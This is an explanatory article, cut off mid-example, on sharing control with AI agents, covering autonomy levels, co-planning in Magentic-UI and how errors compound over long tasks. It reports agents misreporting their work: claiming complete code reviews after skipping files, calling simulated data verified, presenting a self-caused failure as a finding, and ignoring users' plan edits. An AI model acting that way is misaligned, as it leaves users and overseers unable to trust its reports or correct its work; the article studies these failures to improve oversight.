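# Human control over AI-agent workflows: sharing control to make agents steerable and reliable

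## What does it mean to share control with an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions toward a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a code runner. A chatbot answers a question with text, whereas an agent built on the same model can open the website, fill in the form and save the file. People now give agents whole workflows. A workflow is the sequence of dependent steps that complete a task, whether a person or an agent does each step. Sharing control means that the person who asked for the work makes some of the decisions and does some of the steps, and the agent handles the rest.

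Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets conditions for inclusion instead. A product has to make at least three tool calls on its own, act on its surroundings as well as talk about them, and handle incomplete instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) adds that the model is only one part of an agent. The model runs inside a "harness", the software that sets its tools, memory, permissions and approval prompts. It also has an environment to act on and a person or institution that delegates the job. Changing the harness can change the results even when the model stays the same. This matters for human control because nearly everything a user can see or touch, from the plan on the screen to the stop button, belongs to the harness.

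### A trip to the aquarium

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave employees of a large technology firm a small task. The task was to calculate how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets if they visited the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year.

Written out, the saving is 4 × (2a + c + t) − P, where a is the day price for an adult, c the price for the five-year-old, t the price for the two-year-old (possibly nothing) and P the cost of the passes. The workflow behind the formula has five steps:

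1. Find a source for the prices, preferably the aquarium's own website.
2. Look up the day price for each member of the family.
3. Find the pass or passes that cover all four, and what they cost.
4. Do the sum.
5. Report the saving.

Step 4 is simple arithmetic. The difficulty is in steps 2 and 3, where the request leaves things open. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, so there was no single value for a. It had a separate price for residents of Washington State, and the request doesn't mention where the family lives. The agent often failed to find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Someone has to settle each of these points, and the formula multiplies any error. An adult price that is off by 2 dollars changes the answer by 16 dollars, because two adults go four times. Even though a person could step in at any moment, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended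 in a wrong figure.

The participants worked with Magentic-UI, an experimental interface from Microsoft Research that let them act at four points. In co-planning, Magentic-UI displays a plan before the work starts, and the user can rewrite it. A parent could add "we live in Seattle" or remove a ticket reseller. In co-execution, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call "co-tasking", the user can take over the browser while the task is running, click through to the right page and hand back control. In action approval, the agent waits for the user's permission before taking a step that would be hard to undo. In verification, the user can check the final answer against the trace, the record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and screenshots.

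The aquarium question doesn't require the user's approval, because looking up prices does no harm. If the parent adds "and buy whichever is cheaper," the agent also has to make a payment. An approval prompt before the payment would let the parent stop the charge to the family's credit card, but it wouldn't correct a mistake in the calculation that led to the purchase.

### Steering, oversight and reliability

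Steering means changing what an agent is doing, or is about to do, so that the result fits what the user wants. Oversight means watching and judging the agent's work, and correcting or stopping it when needed. Reliability is how often the finished work is correct and free of harmful side effects. Improving one of these does not necessarily improve the others.

Suppose the parent edits the plan so that the agent uses only the official website, and the agent complies. If it then can't find the child's price and guesses, the figure is wrong even though the steering worked. Or suppose the parent reads the whole trace and spots the guess, but the agent gives the same number when told to look again. The oversight was good, but the steering failed. An agent that took no instructions after the first request couldn't be steered, but it might still be very reliable, getting the figure right 99 times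 in 100.

Steering an agent depends on noticing its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that a user has to find and define a problem before correcting it. If an agent picks museum tickets for the wrong day, a user who hasn't seen the date can't use the interface's controls to fix it. Zhu and Cai make a similar point from an engineering perspective when they warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. They also warn against inferring reliability from a single success. On τ-bench, a set of service tasks for agents, a system that sometimes completes a task can do much worse when it has to succeed on every repeated trial. A demonstration in which an agent handles an aquarium visit correctly shows that it can do so, but gives little evidence that it will for the next family.

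### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without human involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as something developers choose, and they grade it by the role that remains for the user. Their five roles, applied to the aquarium, look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The aquarium task |
|---|---|---|---|
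| 1 | Operator | Plans and drives the work; calls on the agent for help | The parent finds the ticket page and asks the agent to do the sum |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, does some of the steps, takes over at any time | The parent looks up the passes and leaves the day tickets to the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Answers questions, states preferences, requests changes | The agent asks whether the family will come at weekends |
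| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, clears blockages, allows or refuses consequential actions | The agent settles on weekday prices alone and returns only when it needs a login or is about to pay |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; can switch everything off | A figure arrives |

To show that the level is a design choice, Feng and colleagues take one request through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Small differences between neighbouring levels change a lot for the user. At level 2, the user types directly into the plan and the agent's text. At level 3, the user can comment, pause the agent and ask for a revision, but may have no means of taking over. When it's time to write up the findings, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report. A level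 4 agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to approve it, which leaves the user a much narrower decision. Feng and colleagues also worry about rubber-stamping at level 4, where a user who has stopped paying attention approves things carelessly.

They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to intervene. They allow for exceptions, such as a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside, or material so complex that a user who intervened would introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided alone. The second exception is important because it means human involvement can make the finished work worse. The levels between the extremes are the most relevant to shared control, and Staufer and colleagues listed only products that reached at least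 level 2.

Feng and colleagues' labels are easy to confuse with those of an older scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, also covers the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. Those levels are named for the AI's role, so "consultant" means an AI that does substantial work when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for the human. Morris and colleagues also expect higher autonomy to come with more capable models, while Feng and colleagues hold that a very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action.

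Their own proposal for measuring autonomy is slightly at odds with that claim. In what they call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and a standby user then becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's autonomy level is determined by the least involvement needed to reach that rate. But a better model would need less help and so would score as more autonomous, even if its interface stayed the same. The test seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle rather than how much its developers gave it, though the latter matters more to users.

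### Agency, and how it differs from autonomy

Agency is the power to decide and act within a workflow, and a person and an agent can share it in different proportions. The parent who picks the day of the visit and leaves the price search to the agent keeps some agency and gives some to the agent. Other authors treat agency as a property of a single party. Feng and colleagues define it as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in an AI agent depends largely on its tools. They distinguish agency from autonomy. For example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums without supervision, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

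Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, and give it five levels of its own. The lowest is a model that only reasons over text the user supplies. An agent that reads websites is at level 3, one that makes changes it can easily undo is at level 4, and one that makes payments or final submissions is at level 5. Answering the aquarium question is a level 3 job, and buying the passes is a level 5 job. Whether the parent has to approve the purchase is a matter of autonomy, and approval does not make the passes any more refundable.

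Safin and Balta disagree with Feng and colleagues about whether agency and autonomy can vary freely. They argue that more autonomy gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes, so a reliable system must limit its agency to what the model can handle alone. They consider an agent that monitors new legislation around the clock sensible if it may only read, but one that files contracts around the clock is mostly aspirational for now. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a developer can set agency and autonomy separately, as Feng and colleagues maintain, even though some combinations are reckless.

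### Where these ideas come from

Engineers had to divide control between people and machines long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators manage underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They focused on supervisory control, in which a machine with its own sensors and computer runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. Engineers in that field distinguished sharing control, where the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task entirely to the other. One experimental arm showed a problem with trading control back: the operator could take over by pulling on the stick, but the stick's position might not match the arm's at that moment.

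Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels of automation, from a person making all the decisions to a computer making them all. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, they meant the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended it as guidance for designers. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea by separating four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages suit the aquarium example better than a single level does, because an agent could collect every price on the website without help and still leave the parent to decide which day's price should count.

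By the late 1990s the argument was about office software. One camp wanted programs that sense what the user is doing and act on it, and the other wanted better tools for users to work with directly. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for combining the two approaches. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a collection of essays from the same year, describes the general idea as a flexible strategy in which either the human or the computer may take the lead, and each contributes what it does best at the most suitable time.

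Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program. It read an incoming message, estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment, and then waited, asked or went ahead, depending on that estimate and the costs of a mistake. The user could summon it with a click or dismiss it with "not now". If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz preferred a system that does less, correctly, when it is unsure. An agent that followed this principle would answer the aquarium question with a range, or with one figure for weekdays and another for weekends. LookOut's mistakes were easier to catch, though, because the user was looking at the calendar and could see at once that the week was wrong. An error in an estimated ticket price is harder to notice once the price has been added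 into a total.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses chemical plants and flight decks, argues that automation itself makes a machine hard to supervise. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so the person who takes over in an emergency is out of practice when the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also lose track of the current situation. In plants under manual control, they might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and somebody who has only watched an automatic system has no such feel. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.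 Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In another of Bainbridge's ironies, a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the remaining parts of a task harder by removing the easy ones.

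Bainbridge's concern about time pressure applies less to a family using an AI agent to compare ticket prices, since they have all evening and she granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Her point about knowledge applies to AI agents almost unchanged. A parent who looks up the tickets by hand finds out that prices change from day to day, but if they receive only a total, they don't learn this and have no reason to check which day the total is for. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) studies this problem in agents that work through long tasks. Its benchmark measures whether a monitor can find the consequential choices an agent made without bringing them to the user's attention, including the assumptions it made where the instructions were incomplete.

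Bainbridge recommended that when a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods, and at a pace, that the person can follow, even if a faster method exists. An agent pricing aquarium tickets this way would go through them one at a time and put each price next to the page it came from. It would take longer than an agent that returns a single number, but the parent could see which price was a guess.

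## Why is a long task easy to hand over and hard to steer?

The aquarium request fits in one sentence, and the agent can start on it at once. Steering the agent takes more work because the parent has to know which of its choices matter, see them in time and say what should happen instead. Each of these gets harder as the workflow gets longer. This difficulty has five main causes, and a bad run often has several of them.

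### The request leaves out requirements

Users can't ask for things they don't know about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, tests agents on this in 50 simulated work environments containing 1,789 files. In one case, a client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. US rules generally let sellers exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly concluded that either date would qualify. It didn't mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale ran late. Nothing in the answer gave her a reason to ask about that deadline.

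Writing longer requests helps only up to a point. The parent can't specify which day's price to use before learning that the price depends on the day. A long task has more of these undecided details, and many of them become apparent only during the work.

### The agent fills the gaps and doesn't report it

When a request leaves something open, the agent has to guess in order to continue. This does little harm if it reports the guess, since "I assumed weekday prices" gives the parent something to correct, but often it doesn't. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent assigned to check some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified anyway. In other runs, an agent passed a tool a dummy value, such as placeholder text in place of a map service's access key, and the tool reported success.

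Smyth and colleagues (2026), whose results Wang and colleagues cite, measured similar behavior in coding agents. The agents skipped files they were told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

### Later steps build on an early error

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may process or produce, too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone reading the write-up would see a finding backed by data, and would have to check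 the experiment's settings to discover that it was an artefact.

In a stranger example, an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead of finding Alex in the company chat, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues point out that no single step is a familiar model error, and that the damage comes from how the steps connect. A user who checked halfway through would have read that the agent was waiting for Alex, and might have seen no reason to intervene.

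### The user's criteria change

People form some requirements only after they see a result. Suppose the agent reports that annual passes would save the family 40 dollars. The parent had assumed that any saving would do, but now realises that 40 dollars isn't worth committing to four visits. Or the agent mentions that one pass also admits a guest, and the parent starts thinking about the grandmother. Neither the parent nor the agent made a mistake at the start, but the parent now has a different question because of what the agent found.

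Other criteria exist from the start but are hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, to design a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a chart cluttered with too much information, whereas an Epoch designer made a simple one. Most people could look at the cluttered chart and say what to take out, but it is much harder to write a rule in advance that would have prevented the clutter. A user's best instructions may therefore come halfway through the task, when an agent that accepts instructions only at the beginning can't use them.

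### A late correction wastes work

If the parent says "we'd go on Saturdays" before the search begins, the agent has nothing to redo, but if they say it at the end, the agent has to look up the prices again, redo the sum and rewrite its recommendation. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median distance between an error and its visible symptom was about two-thirds of the run. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer work. If an error in such a task stayed hidden for two-thirds of the run, the agent would do about 27 minutes of work based on it before the symptom appeared. A user might then reasonably settle for a slightly wrong result.

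Some work can't be redone at all. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people stop watching an agent, checking still happens, but often too late to prevent anything. A checkpoint that comes after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". They looked for descriptions of controls in 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. They found clear descriptions of monitoring traces in 37 documents, of checkpoint placement in 6 and of recovery in 2. These counts show that outsiders can learn how an agent's actions get recorded much more easily than how anyone would stop or repair them. They don't show how many systems lack such controls, because developers may have controls that they don't publish.

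### How small errors compound

Suppose a task has twenty steps, all of them necessary, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

One run in three contains an error, even though a step picked at random is correct 49 times out of 50.

Now add checks that catch and repair a share c of the errors before the next step uses them. The error rate per step falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × (1 − c), and the chance of a clean run becomes

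(1 − 0.02 × (1 − c))²⁰.

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Error rate left per step | Clean runs, 20 steps | Clean runs, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 67% | 13% |
| Half | 1% | 82% | 37% |
| Nine in ten | 0.2% | 96% | 82% |

A check improves a run's chance of success only if the errors it finds are also fixed.

Real steps aren't independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Suppose one run in ten starts from a misunderstanding that spoils a fifth of its steps, while the other nine runs go perfectly. The average error rate per step is still 2%, but about 90% of runs are clean instead of 67%. However, checks may help less, because a checker who shares the misunderstanding will pass every spoiled step.

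Errors also seem to make later errors more likely. In an experiment cited by Wang and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed but planted wrong outputs in the record of earlier steps, and accuracy on later steps fell. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since a hard task could cause both the failed edit and the difficulty afterwards.

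Still, 57.2% is a lot of recoveries, and the formula leaves them out because it counts a run as failed at the first mistake. An agent that clicks on the wrong link, sees the wrong page and goes back has lost a few seconds. Wang and colleagues show how much this matters using a model with made-up values. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never recover, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, the same as in the simple formula. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% are clean. Halving the error rate without any recovery would only raise the 5% to 22%.

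Meyerson and colleagues (2025) completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into small pieces, checking each one for errors and using votes to settle the answer. This works when there is a way to tell whether a piece is right. Agents are worse at correcting errors that don't produce an error message. Kraishan (2026), another of the studies that Wang and colleagues draw on, put faults into agents' tools and found that the agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Last year's ticket price is a plausible wrong value, so an agent may be more likely to miss it than a broken ticket page.

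### Where errors enter, and what could reach them

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. The runs came from two public collections, and 88 of them were attempts to answer questions that mostly require web research. Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, how it spread and what might have stopped it.

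The errors came early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 42% of runs, the original fault was a wrong decision that an agent made despite having adequate information. In 26% it was a fabrication, where an agent claimed a fact or a check that it had no basis for, and in 11% an agent misread or dropped something it had seen. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in the 88 research runs. In 37 of these, Claude traced the error to an earlier step, usually because the plan or the list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the "decisive" step acted on.

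Wang and colleagues name seven ways in which errors develop over a long run. Several can occur together. The aquarium examples here are illustrations.

| Dynamic | What happens | Runs (of 95) | In the aquarium task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The agent keeps something wrong and reuses it | 74 | A guessed youth price goes into the total |
| Observability debt | The record lacks the links needed to find the cause | 44 | Nothing shows which page a price came from |
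| Repeated exposure | More steps give an error more chances to occur | 38 | The agent looks up twelve prices instead of four |
| Drift | The work departs from the stated goal or plan | 36 | The agent starts comparing hotel packages |
| Cascade | One error affects several later events | 23 | A wrong date changes every ticket price |
| Resource exhaustion | The run uses up its time or budget | 18 | The agent reloads a broken page until time runs out |
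| External impact | Going back leaves effects in the outside world | 0 | The agent has already bought the wrong passes |

The zero in the last row reflects the test environments. Agents that answer questions in a sandbox have little opportunity to damage anything outside it, so the study can't show how often agents cause such damage when people let them use their email or credit cards.

In 72% of the runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Nineteen times an agent acknowledged the contradiction and carried on as before. In 34 runs the agents responded to signs of trouble, usually with a new plan or another try, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form. A user who tells an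 agent to "try again" without naming the wrong assumption risks the same result.

Claude also judged which controls would have seen each error and been able to reach it:

| Control | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge who reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A task contract that fixes the goal, the limits and the test of success at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual website, file or system before acting | 43% |
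| A rule that stops runs which have stalled | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Different errors call for different controls. Recording sources was the most direct remedy in 20 runs, mostly fabrications, which a rule against storing unsourced claims would have kept out. That rule does not help when an agent has good sources but is working on the wrong question. In ten runs, the agent in charge gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, and catching the error required someone to compare that version with the user's original request. Rewinding the agents to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the agents would have repeated the error after rewinding because the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule.

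One model judged that human review would have helped in a third of the runs and would have been the most direct remedy in none. This is weak evidence against human control, because no people took part in the runs, nobody reran them with any of the controls in place, and Wang and colleagues didn't check the model's records against human annotators. A person could also write or approve the task contract, which the model rated much higher than human review.

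One result doesn't depend on Claude's judgment because it comes from a text search of the larger research collection. In 26 of the 58 runs by Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, the model provider's content filter crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators blamed another agent for 21 of those failures, most often the one that browsed the web.

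### How capable agents are in late 2026

Both collections date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from evaluations at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed nearly twice as long per task. Mollick (2026) used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and found, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, that it still falls behind people in places, but no longer because of simple errors and hallucinations.

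Epoch AI's October 2026 round of tests covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues call this a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. The models did better on well-defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch had dropped one job, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try.

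In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the employee standard. The tasks came from one organisation with high standards, and other employers might accept more of the work. But October's score of 65% doesn't mean that a person has 65% less work to do, because they still have to find out which parts are wrong.

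### Would better models remove the problem?

More capable agents will need less steering, but they will still fail when a request leaves out information they need. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish twenty steps without an error 98% of the time, which removes most failures of skill. A failure is one of skill if a competent person given the same request and materials would get the task right. If that person would have to come back and ask, the request was missing information.

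Most of the failures described here come from a lack of skill. Epoch's designer made a good chart, though experience of the house style must have helped. A good accountant would have told Anna about the deadline, and a careful researcher would have noticed the token budget. Of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, only four began with a defective brief. Better models can in principle fix the other 91, and models are getting better at handling what users leave unsaid. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to respect limits that the user sets or the environment implies.

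The four in 95 shouldn't reassure anyone too much, though, because people who write benchmark questions generally aim for a single correct answer, which leaves little room for a particular user's preferences. Ordinary requests can depend on facts about the user, and no page on the aquarium's website says whether this family lives in Washington State. Two families can send the same sentence and need different figures, so an agent that gives both the same figure will be wrong for one of them, however capable it is.

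This limits how reliable an agent can be, however well it carries out the steps. An agent that performs every step perfectly may still have to guess three things the user didn't mention. If it guesses each correctly 90% of the time and the guesses are independent, it delivers what the user wanted in 0.9³, or about 73%, of cases. That is barely better than the agent with twenty steps and a 2% error rate. A better model can guess more accurately, perhaps from the family's calendar or earlier requests, and ask at the right times, but it can't look up a decision the parent hasn't made yet.

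Failures caused by a lack of skill may persist even as agents improve, if people give better agents longer tasks. An agent with a 2% chance of error at each step completes a 20-step task without an error about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). An agent that errs a quarter as often, on a task four times as long, also succeeds about 67% of the time (0.995⁸⁰). The longer task will probably also involve more preferences that the user hasn't stated, so the better agent may make more decisions on the user's behalf than the worse one did.

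## Does planning with the agent before it starts help?

In co-planning, a person and an agent settle the steps of a task before the work starts, so the user puts in effort when corrections are easiest to make. For this to help the aquarium family, something in the plan has to make the parent think about the day of the visit, and the agent then has to do what the parent wrote. Experiments have found problems with both.

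### How Magentic-UI makes and follows a plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the interface from the aquarium experiment. The interface runs a team of agents. The Orchestrator communicates with the user, writes the plan and assigns the work. WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer reads and converts files. The user is also treated as a team member, so the Orchestrator can assign them a step, such as solving a CAPTCHA.

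Each step of a plan has three parts: an agent, a title and details. A plan for the aquarium question might read:

| Agent | Title | Details |
|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Find the day prices | Look up tickets for two adults and children aged five and two on the Seattle Aquarium's website |
| WebSurfer | Find the annual passes | Find the cheapest pass or passes that cover all four |
| Coder | Calculate the saving | Multiply the day total by four and subtract the cost of the passes |

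If the Orchestrator judges the request unclear, it asks the user a question before writing the plan. Once the plan is written, the user can edit the steps directly, send a message asking for changes or have the Orchestrator start again. Each round of edits produces an updated plan, and no work begins until the user accepts one.

The Orchestrator then works through the plan in a loop:

1. It reviews progress on the current step.
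2. If the plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.
3. If the step is complete, it moves to the next, or writes the final answer if no steps remain.
4. It tells the right agent what to do and goes back to the start of the loop.

A plan can still change after the user accepts it, and it tends to be short. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps, and the longest had nine. A two-step plan is easy to read but leaves out most of the agent's choices. The plan in the table doesn't mention the day of the visit or the discount for Washington residents, the two things the parent most needs to settle.

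### What users get out of it

Mozannar and colleagues expected co-planning to help in four ways. A plan could expose a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task. Users could also add what they know. For example, an agent told to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might go to Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official one. In some fields, the user may plan better than the agent. And a user who has agreed to the steps may not need to watch the agent as closely.

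Twelve people tried Magentic-UI, running three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and answering the aquarium question. Participants often edited the plans, usually to add a personal preference. Several found this easy, and one found it easier than writing a plan from scratch. Four participants thought Magentic-UI followed its plans faithfully, but three saw it ignore their changes. In one run, it used Monday's aquarium prices after the participant had told it to use a weekend day. The study supports the idea that plans draw out preferences, but it had no comparison group without plans, so it can't show that planning improved the answers. Magentic-UI did complete more benchmark tasks with help from a simulated user, but that user helped both before and during the work, so planning alone may not explain the gain.

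*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the idea that some users plan better than the agent. The researchers gave 20 professionals, from designers to data scientists, half an hour with a coding agent to predict which employees would leave, an exercise that a large software company had used in hiring. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information. Left to itself, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used to predict it. Because this was circular, the resulting accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work.

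Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions. They understood their results better but finished less of the task. Participants who delegated more got further but were more likely to hand in something invalid. The study had 20 participants and no plan editor, so it can't show whether co-planning would have helped the novices. The results do suggest that a plan is most useful to someone who already knows what could go wrong. People who give an agent a task because it lies outside their expertise may not have that knowledge.

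### Steps, graphs and programs

Magentic-UI writes plans in ordinary sentences because both the user and the Orchestrator can work from them. Mozannar and colleagues note that a plan written as a program would be more flexible but harder for users to understand. A graph, with boxes for subtasks and arrows for dependencies, falls between the two in flexibility and ease of understanding.

| Form | In the aquarium task | What it makes easy | What it makes hard |
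|---|---|---|---|
| List of steps | "Find the day prices", then "Find the annual passes" | Rewriting a step in everyday words | Seeing which later steps a change affects |
| Graph | Two searches side by side, with arrows leading to the calculation | Tracing where each number goes | Keeping every arrow correct after an edit |
| Program | "If the youth price is missing, stop and ask" | Rules for repeated steps and exceptions | Reading or changing it without knowing how to program |

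The choice also affects whether the agent does what the plan says. When a plan is written in sentences, the model reads it along with the rest of its input and may depart from it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, gave each model its own plan as text and checked whether it completed the steps in order. On three benchmarks, covering household tasks in a simulated home, web browsing and software repair, between 22% and 45% of runs kept to the plan in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and 12% did in the ninth. Figures were higher on a fourth benchmark, also of web tasks. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37–50% of runs and to plans of six or seven steps in 5–21%. These numbers are rough, because the automatic check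 agreed only modestly with human annotators, though about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

Oota and colleagues then moved the plan out of the model's instructions and into the software that controls it, making the plan more like a program. DeepSeek-V4 completed 48% of the household tasks with the plan as text, 56% when the software held it to a fixed plan, 63% when it could revise the rest of the plan after each step, and 84% when it divided the task into subgoals for separate workers. Trying several plans and keeping the best run gave 92%, though the extra attempts gave that method an advantage. Forcing the agent to follow its plan accounts for only a small part of the gain, and most of it came from methods that organised the work differently or allowed for the first plan being wrong.

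An AI model also graded the household plans, but its grades were only weakly correlated with success (0.18 at most). Most plans got high grades, which left little variation to correlate with success. Still, a plan that seems sensible is weaker evidence of a good outcome than a reader might think.

A plan can steer an agent without improving its work. *The Default Trap* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, measured both effects in the same runs. In one set of retail tasks, the plans shifted the agent's first choice of what to look up by 93 percentage points, but the agent completed 80% of the tasks with no plan and 78% or 76% with one of the two plans. Across all nine groups of runs, the effect of adding a plan ranged from a 19-point drop in success to an 8-point rise. In a larger study of 16,991 runs by programming agents, Liu and colleagues found that suitable plans raised success and poor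 plans did worse than no plan (cited in *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026). Giving users control over the plan can therefore lower success if their changes make the plan worse.

### Editing a plan as a graph

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a plan editor called AMBIPOM to compare ways of changing a plan. Its plans are directed acyclic graphs. Each node is a subtask for one of four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning. Arrows take a node's output to the later nodes that need it, and they never form a loop.

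They describe every edit by its mode, scope and level. The mode is structural if users change the graph directly, and semantic if they write feedback for a language model to act on. The scope is either the whole plan or a part the user has selected. The level is low for a single change, such as deleting an arrow, and high for an edit that combines several changes, such as merging two nodes or splitting one.

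Write P₀ for the old plan, P′ for the new plan, Δ for the user's change and S₀ for the selected part. The main kinds of edit are then:

| Edit | New plan |
|---|---|
| Direct change to the graph | P′ = apply_ops(P₀, Δ) |
| Written feedback on the whole plan | P′ = planner(P₀, Δ) |
| Written feedback on a selected part | P′ = planner(S₀, Δ) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀) |

Here apply_ops is ordinary software that makes exactly the change it receives. The planner is a language model, so it may misread the feedback or change more than the user wanted. P₀ \ S₀ is everything outside the selection, and ⊕ joins the rewritten part back onto it. AMBIPOM can also merge and split automatically, with the model proposing the operations and apply_ops carrying them out.

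Suppose the aquarium plan has four nodes:

- A (search) finds the three day prices.
- B (search) finds the cost of the passes.
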